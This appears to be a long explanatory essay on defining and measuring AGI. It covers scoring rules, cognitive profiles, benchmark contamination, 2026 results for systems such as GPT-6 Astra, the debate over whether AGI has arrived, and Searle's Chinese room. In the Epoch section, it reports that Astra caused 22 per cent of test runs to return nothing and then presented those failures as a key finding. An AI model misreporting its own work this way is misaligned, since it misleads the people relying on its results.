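| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |

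The same modest improvement adds three percentage points under one rule, 54 under another, and nothing to the count of half marks.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. He proposes looking at a whole family of means,

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where the *s* are the ten scores. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further the result approaches the weakest score. Fourati averages M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. Starting from an average of 58 per cent for GPT-5, a point above the published total, he gets 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

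Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could have a total of 90 and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommended publishing its score for each ability along with the total. On Fourati's measure, a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score only about 36 per cent.

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, but the results then depend on the number chosen. In GPT-5's published row, treating the zero as a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15 per cent. Treating it as a hundredth gives 39 per cent, although no ordinary test could distinguish those two scores. Fourati also supports his figure of 24 per cent by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of abstract reasoning. But percentages on different tests have no common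 unit, so the similarity is little evidence for either figure.

A more basic objection applies to any rule under which one zero decides the overall score. A person blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. They do many things by touch and hearing that others do by sight, and the rule gives no credit for this compensation. A zero for long-term memory is more damaging, since a worker who forgot everything overnight could hardly learn a job. Whether a weakness is fatal depends on which ability is missing, so it can't be determined by a formula that treats all ten alike.

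*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses an even stricter rule. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of tests, and only its worst result in each family counts. If each ability in GPT-5's row were scored by its worst part, only three would be above zero: knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Reasoning, which has five parts, would fall from 7 to 0 because GPT-5 failed one of them, working out an unstated rule from feedback.

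Even the plain average depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Earlier versions of the CHC theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent. They acknowledge that equal weighting is one of many possibilities.

### A profile measured against people

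In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed dropping the total and reporting only a profile. Their framework also comes from Google DeepMind, and three of its authors had worked on the grid of levels. It has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it throughout.

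The procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, differ in format and difficulty, and undergo an audit by an independent third party.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
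3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The second step adds a comparison with a sample of people, which the CHC-based score lacks. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether four marks out of ten is better than most adults manage or worse than nearly all of them. The same people take every test, so the comparison group stays the same across skills, unlike in the grid of levels.

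According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would not pass the second test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten, since the chance is ½ for each. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would pass. Since people are uneven too, a machine needs to be below the median in more than one faculty to count as unusually uneven.

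Anyone who uses a profile to claim that a machine is human-level still needs a rule for what the profile must look like. "Above the median in all ten" is the weakest-ability rule with percentiles in place of marks. But readers who prefer another rule can apply it to the profile themselves.

Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people don't use the bare model. They admit that this is awkward, since it resembles saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the sample get the same tools.

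Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, describe internet search and feeding a model a huge amount of text at once in place of lasting memory as "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. An assistant that keeps notes on its user and looks them up the next day might therefore do well on memory in one framework and badly in the other. The notes may be good enough for an employer, but not for someone who wants to know whether the machine learns from experience.

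No system has a published profile yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical profiles and report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Questions the machine has seen before

A benchmark loses much of its value once its questions are in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new questions of some kind, and a quarter of the test was in its training data with the answers. If it remembers those answers perfectly, it will score

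0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70.

The extra ten points come from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the tests. They advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or use new ones of the same kind.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, announced in October that 60 per cent of its overall index now came from tests with private questions or answers. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good, so Burnell and colleagues want an independent auditor to see both the tasks and the results.

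Even when test questions are kept private, a developer can train a model on thousands of exercises of the same type. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the computer scientist François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a model can gain from enough training data, rather than intelligence. Skill gained this way can fairly count if the claim concerns only the tasks on the list, since people also practise for examinations, and an accountant who became good through practice is still good at accounts. But general intelligence includes handling new kinds of task, so a measure of it needs some tasks for which nobody could have trained the machine.

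Small changes to a question can also show that a score depends on luck or familiar wording. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly varied (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). A model that gets a question right four times out of five looks good on a single attempt, but if its attempts are independent, it will be right five times in a row only about a third of the time.

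### Who chooses the test?

A company that announces AGI can pick whichever tasks, people and rule suit its product, and it may not have to specify any of them. The AGI Society pointed out that when the head of Nvidia and OpenAI's president declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition, test or threshold. The society also noted that OpenAI's work on a famous problem about fluid flow, announced within days of those statements, came from a different and more capable model than the one under discussion. Combining the best results of several machines does not show that any one of them is general.

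Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. The grid of levels, the CHC-based score and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another grader might reach different results, but the definitions' thresholds are enough to show that they disagree.

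Two of the three frameworks come from a company that builds AI systems, so it has an interest in how those systems are measured. Aguilera Briones compares this to a firm writing its own safety standard, which may be sound but which outsiders have reason to check. Morris and colleagues suggested one safeguard, a living benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. A critic can then show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Whoever claims that the system matches people can still argue about how many such failures matter, so it would help to set the pass mark, the comparison group and the permitted tools before anybody knows the scores.

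### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists have good evidence that many tests are valid for people, but that evidence may not apply to machines.

A person's ability to hold a long list of words in mind and rearrange it is some evidence of how well they reason, because limits on working memory also limit reasoning. A language model has the whole list in its input and does not have to hold it in mind, so the same test is not informative about its reasoning in this way. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but none for on-the-spot reasoning.

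A further difficulty is that the CHC theory describes how people differ from each other. If all healthy adults do something equally well, their scores don't differ, so factor analysis cannot detect the ability, however important it is. For example, there is no need to test whether an adult knows that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A machine might lack such an ability and still do well on every test that psychologists had found useful for telling people apart.

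One of the statistical methods that Burnell and colleagues mention, item response theory, gives a way to look for trouble. In its simplest version, the chance that someone with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A person whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and a person one unit below has a 27 per cent chance. The model assumes that if one question is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everybody. If a machine solves the questions that people find hard and fails those they find easy, no single ability value θ describes it, and placing it at "the 70th percentile for reasoning" would be misleading. Researchers can check for this pattern before they publish a percentile.

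Morris and colleagues accepted that human tests might not be valid for machines, and they favoured tasks that resemble things people value in ordinary life. The results of such tasks need less interpretation, because one can check whether a machine has repaired a program without knowing which ability it used. But success at one job is a poor guide to success at another, which is why researchers wanted to measure broad abilities. Burnell and colleagues would use several kinds of task for each faculty, so that a trick that works on one format would fail on another. They recognise that researchers still have to find out whether the faculty scores predict how well machines do real work. If systems with high planning scores did no better at long projects than systems with low ones, the planning tests would not be measuring planning in machines.

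Burnell and colleagues state that their framework covers what a system accomplishes, not how, so it favours no particular way of building one. Their definition of reasoning is a partial exception, because it normally excludes automatic pattern matching, which is a condition on the process. Two systems could give identical answers while only one of them met that condition. New and varied tasks will often separate the two, because a system that relies on familiar patterns should fail when the pattern is unfamiliar. If both pass every task they are given, they will have the same profile.

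## Do the AI systems of 2026 match people across many fields?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes both of them. Brockman was more cautious than Huang. According to Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", though he also told an interviewer that he personally thought "we're there".

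Neither man named a test. Within hours, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

By December 2026, AI systems had a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some fields and far below it in others. They had solved mathematical problems that everyone had failed to solve, and Astra had learned simple new games in fewer actions than a typical person needs. Language models could pass for people in short conversations. But when experts judged whole pieces of professional work, the systems usually fell short of human professionals.

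The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and found that none of them is generally accepted. It relied on earlier GPT models rather than Astra for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something its designers cannot explain. Other tests need a robot, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a house it has never seen. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

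The society concluded that Astra's results are evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that nobody had directly evaluated the model on others. It collected these scores, most of which OpenAI had reported:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
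| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work with typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automated work | 41.4% |

The table has no human scores, so it does not show whether Astra is above or below people on any of these tests.

### Problems with checkable answers

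FrontierMath is a set of math problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and the hardest problems are in Tier 4. These come from many branches of mathematics, so probably no single mathematician could match Astra's score.

Somebody already knew the answers to the FrontierMath problems. In 2026 AI systems also settled questions that nobody had been able to answer:

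- **The cycle double cover conjecture** is about networks in which no single link is the only connection between two parts. It states that one can always choose a collection of closed loops that uses every link exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, the outlines of the four faces do this for the six edges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved the problem, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).
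- **The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture** dates from 2008. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. A research system running an unreleased model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proved it by the third day of a run, as Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported.
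- **The Navier–Stokes problem** is about the equations of fluid flow. An internal OpenAI model proved that a smooth outside force can drive a flow to infinite speed. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Computers have checked every step of the last two proofs. On these problems, the systems did better than the best people in the world. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can easily reject a wrong proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Developers can also train models on problems that a program marks. No similar check exists for a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with a client, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to success in those tasks.

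Astra leads in mathematics but not in programming, although computers can check much of the work in both fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what happens. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Because the games are new and need very little background knowledge, they come closer than an exam does to testing whether a machine can handle a new kind of task.

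The foundation that runs the test first had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who finished. This standard is slightly higher than the average player's because it excludes those who failed. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought a machine would need to explore much more even in games it could solve.

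Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. In it, a model can carry forward only the notes it decides to write, and loses the rest of its reasoning between one request and the next. A person in that position would forget every line of thought except what was on a notepad. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it becomes too long, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

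| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its best result in the Standard harness by 34 points. Constantin also found that much of the launch coverage had mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

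That is still an eightfold improvement in the same harness, so the title of Constantin's article is an overstatement. In July OpenAI had already given Sol retained reasoning and compaction, which only tripled its scores. The harness made a large difference, but getting close to 100 per cent also required a better model.

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games in the Standard harness. A third harness let Astra write and run code, and Astra built separate programs for finding its way through the maze, fighting, and predicting the patrols. The human players had no such tools, so their results are not comparable with that run.

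Cost is another difference. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, while people received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts.

The foundation called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of general intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

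In longer games, whether AI systems match people depends heavily on which people they are compared with. *Slay the Spire* is a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 per cent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. Models can draw on a lot of information about this game, which is nearly ten years old. On the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel, Astra won 35 per cent of its runs, compared with about 95 per cent for top players. In the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, Epoch AI found that the best models now do better on average than the median person.

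### Conversation

In a Turing test at the University of California, San Diego, in March 2025, each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then had to choose which was human. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the real people, as Erika Johnson of the university reported. GPT-4.5's result was more than double Turing's forecast of about 30 per cent.

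The instructions mattered here too. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without a character to play, it won only 36 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 was also far weaker than Astra at mathematics and professional work, so a machine can evidently pass for a human stranger in a short chat without coming close to human level in other fields.

### Real work

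Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,500 tasks that experts supplied from 55 occupations, including law, finance and manufacturing. The College Fix reported that when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it, the leading models completed less than a quarter of the tasks and none in the hardest tier. OpenAI's figure of 59.3 per cent for Astra is a large advance within the same year, though the model still failed about two in five tasks.

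The Remote Labor Index compares machines with people more directly. It uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges compare the machine's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the machine's is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A machine could be human-level on this index without scoring 100 per cent, because if a second professional of equal skill did every project, judges would presumably prefer the first one's work about half the time. Fable 5's score is still well below 50 per cent.

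Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, described the results for six models on eleven tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centres
- designing research projects

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Graders scored the work against requirements they would also apply to an employee, and 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65 per cent.

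Hong and colleagues explain that this does not mean the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones and a single mistake can spoil a piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other language models. It limited their output length so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, so its report gave a false result, however many other requirements it met.

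In November, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stay with their first attempt. They also struggled to identify the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

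The Epoch study is good evidence because the graders knew the work and applied their normal standard, but it is small, and all the tasks come from one employer. Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try, which makes the verdict look a little worse than it should. If researchers remove each task once a machine masters it, the machine will fail every task that remains. They reported the removal, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

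Evidence from research on AI itself is similar. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is demanding, because the paper's idea had succeeded and most researchers' ideas fail. Testing whether the models were worse than typical researchers would require giving some researchers the same assignment and budget.

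Another benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields, from chip design and biology to law and quantitative trading. When the benchmark appeared in early November, the best model scored only 12 per cent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra led the ranking later that month but did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The designers left out government and real estate because they wanted fields where the most advanced models will be most valuable. This is sensible for tracking the best models, but it makes GDPx less useful for judging whether a machine matches people across the whole range of work.

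These scores may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, used a more informal test in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He counted a machine as AGI if it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out most actual jobs. After trying Fable 5.2 on several difficult assignments, he concluded that it was "almost" AGI.

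One assignment was to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Fable learned how to control the keys by reading the code of two existing apps, then wrote six playable games on the first try. Another was to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but noticed none itself. Mollick found no major errors in the result and thought the final version would have taken people months. A model like this can be extremely useful to someone with good judgement and still fail Epoch's test, which gave it no second chance.

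### The argument that AGI is already here

Seven months before Huang's post, four researchers at San Diego had argued that existing language models were generally intelligent. Theirs is a more careful case than either announcement. In Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a philosopher of science, a specialist in machine learning, a linguist and a philosopher who works on data science set it out in *Nature*. It is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. One can put it in five steps:

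1. People are clear examples of general intelligence, although it comes in degrees and has no exact threshold.
2. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they have it. We infer it from their behaviour, conversation and success with problems, because it is the best explanation of these.
3. Current language models do well at many different kinds of task, often on stronger evidence than we ask of a person.
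4. It would be unfair to apply a stricter standard to machines without a good reason.
5. So the best explanation of what the models do is that they, too, have general intelligence.

The evidence for the third step falls into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, together with competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the models had reached the first two tiers and did not need to reach the third, because hardly any person does. The proofs of 2026 have since supplied some evidence at the third tier, though only in mathematics and from several different systems.

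They also argued that much of what people expect of AGI is not part of general intelligence. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so a machine need not either. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects Astra because it fails at something. It is less effective against the evidence from real work, which compares AI systems with ordinary employees and freelancers.

The article's answers to specific objections drew lively discussion among philosophers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous post that quotes the article at length.

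One objection to calling these systems generally intelligent is that they have no bodies. Chen and colleagues replied that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that paralysis did not reduce the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence. Will Conner answered that Hawking did have a body, and that the real issue is whether a general intelligence must respond to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues' article first describes general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses tasks that involve movement as a human-centred requirement. Story is right that these positions are inconsistent, unless such tasks are few enough to fall under "almost".

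**Machines have no goals of their own.** The article compares a language model with the oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations. ARC-AGI-3 now provides some relevant evidence, because Astra had to work out the goal of each game for itself, although finding a goal set by a game's designer is easier than deciding what is worth doing.

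**Machines learn too slowly.** A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Elisa Freschi objected that the difference in data is so large that children and machines must be learning in different ways. The chess comparison works only if general intelligence means what a system can already do, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI includes learning new things. Astra's record on learning is mixed, since its training took an enormous amount of data but it then learned new games in fewer actions than people needed.

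**Machines make things up.** The article points out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter replied that professors can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky, while language models' errors are much less predictable. Astra, for example, did not recognise its own mistake in its failed experiment at Epoch.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The most important replies dispute the fourth step by giving a reason to treat machines differently. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion, agreed that we infer intelligence from behaviour but insisted that a good inference uses everything we know. Shoppers can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but if they learned that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit, they would be right to look more closely. Similarly, when people answer difficult questions without help,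 we know that they are using a human brain much like our own, whereas we know that a language model came about in a completely different way.

Probability theory makes Maudlin's point precise. Let *I* be the hypothesis that a system is intelligent, *B* its behaviour, and *K* what we know about its origin. Then

P(I | B, K) / P(not-I | B, K) = [P(B | I, K) / P(B | not-I, K)] × [P(I | K) / P(not-I | K)].

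The first fraction on the right measures how strongly the behaviour supports intelligence. Suppose an intelligent person or machine would pass an examination with probability 0.9. A person who understood nothing and had no help might pass with probability 0.001, so a person's pass multiplies the odds of intelligence by 900. A machine trained on thousands of similar examinations might pass with probability 0.3 even if it lacked intelligence, so its pass multiplies the odds only by 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same behaviour can be strong evidence of intelligence in a person and weak evidence in a machine, without prejudice against machines.

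By the same formula, a sceptic should be more impressed by success on problems whose answers were not in the training data. No training text contained a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture or the rules of the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3. It is much harder to see how a system could succeed at these by repeating what it had absorbed, so the probability of the behaviour without intelligence is lower. The "stochastic parrot" objection, that language models only recombine patterns in their training data and must fail on truly new problems, has therefore become much weaker since February. Maudlin would not accept any output as sufficient by itself, arguing that a large enough table of stored answers could produce the right responses without intelligence.

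The Italian pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci published a related reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026). He objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. We do not fully know what produces human thought, he argues, so intelligence is the only available explanation for people's behaviour. But we do know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without adding intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

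No computer program could meet this condition, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. Yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. The same rule would also exclude people if neuroscientists one day explained every sentence they spoke by the activity of nerve cells, but nobody should conclude that those people had never been intelligent. The mechanism might be how intelligence works rather than an alternative to it. "It predicts text" is also a very incomplete explanation of a new proof, because it leaves out how the system found the right steps. Maudlin's version of the objection is stronger, because he asks only that we take the machine's origin into account.

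*Turing cycles*, a blog post, criticises the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The results from 2026 fit this description well, because it is hard to find a single level that describes both the Navier–Stokes proof and the experiment at Epoch.

### General, but at what level?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had claimed even earlier that AGI existed. Their 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was the first general-purpose electronic computer. They argued that later language models would likewise be much better, but that the models of 2023 already had the essential property of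 generality.

Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how well a system performs from how general it is, which people usually combine when they talk about AGI. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He suggests that predicting text is a special task because doing it well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. He accepts that human intelligence does not work this way, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Musser describes his view, along with the doubts of two other veterans of AGI research, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

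If "general" only means able to attempt many kinds of task, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023 that AGI had arrived. But that is a much weaker claim than matching people, as they concede in their comparison with ENIAC. It also doesn't support Huang's announcement, because it implies that AGI did not arrive with Astra's release.

Joscha Bach, one of the two veterans, thinks current machines are not yet general. He would expect a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than a person while being smaller and having read less. His standard for a good design is higher than the human level, since a machine could match people at every task without being that efficient.

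Ben Goertzel, the other veteran, had been working with Astra. He told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't have done himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is a strange objection to a claim that machines have reached human level, since a human-level machine should match a capable researcher. The complaint about creativity is more serious, and Epoch's finding that models reuse existing ideas in research supports it. The new proofs count against it, at least in mathematics, but most came from systems other than the one Goertzel was using.

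## Could a machine do everything people do and still understand nothing?

Suppose a later system has none of the weaknesses that Epoch AI found in GPT-6.2 Astra, and answers every question and finishes every piece of work at least as well as people do. It would meet the breadth standard, but some philosophers argue that it might still understand nothing. Test scores can't refute them, because they already grant the perfect performance. McCarthy's definition from the mailing list doesn't help either, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out, definitions of that kind avoid the question of whether actions that show intelligence in people also show it in machines.

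"Understanding" can mean at least three things here. Take the sentence "The ice on the pond is too thin to walk on."

- **Meaning.** To someone who understands the sentence, "ice" stands for frozen water and isn't just a string of three letters. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality.
- **Grasp of why.** A person can know what the sentence means without knowing why thin ice breaks. Someone who does know can also work out that it is safer to lie flat, because that spreads the weight.
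- **Conscious comprehension.** Following a sentence feels like something, and it feels different from hearing speech in an unknown language.

These kinds of understanding usually occur together in people, but not always. A pupil may know what Pythagoras' theorem states without knowing why it is true, and students often feel they have understood a lecture until they try the exercises. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have intentionality without feelings. Showing that a machine lacks one kind of understanding therefore does not by itself show that it lacks another.

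### The Chinese room

The best-known argument comes from the American philosopher John Searle. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, such a program can answer that he did not, although this is not in the story. The program uses a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants.

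Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for which characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shape. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the characters he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and knows, for example, that one is about a hamburger.

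One can set out the argument like this:

1. Someone who knows no Chinese could carry out any computer program by hand, including one that answers questions in Chinese perfectly.
2. That person would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. So no computer understands Chinese just because it runs a program.

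Searle's conclusion is about meaning. He wrote that a computer has "a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for handling symbols but nothing that the symbols stand for. But his evidence for the second premise is what he would notice from inside the room, so the example also relies on conscious comprehension, and later versions of the argument explicitly addressed consciousness. His conclusion is narrower than people often assume, because he denied only that running a program is enough for thinking. He thought that machines can think, because people are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

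The first premise is true in principle, since a person with unlimited paper and time can follow any program that a computer can. But to choose one word or part of a word, Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind Centaur, needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 70 billion weights. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 4,400 years. This doesn't refute the premise, but it is a reason to be careful with the other two, because readers who find them obvious are probably picturing a man with a rulebook who answers within minutes.

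### Three replies

Searle collected replies from colleagues at several universities. The systems reply, from Berkeley, is an objection to the third premise. The man in the room does only the job of a computer's processor, while the rules and the batches of characters correspond to its program and stored data. Perhaps the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does.

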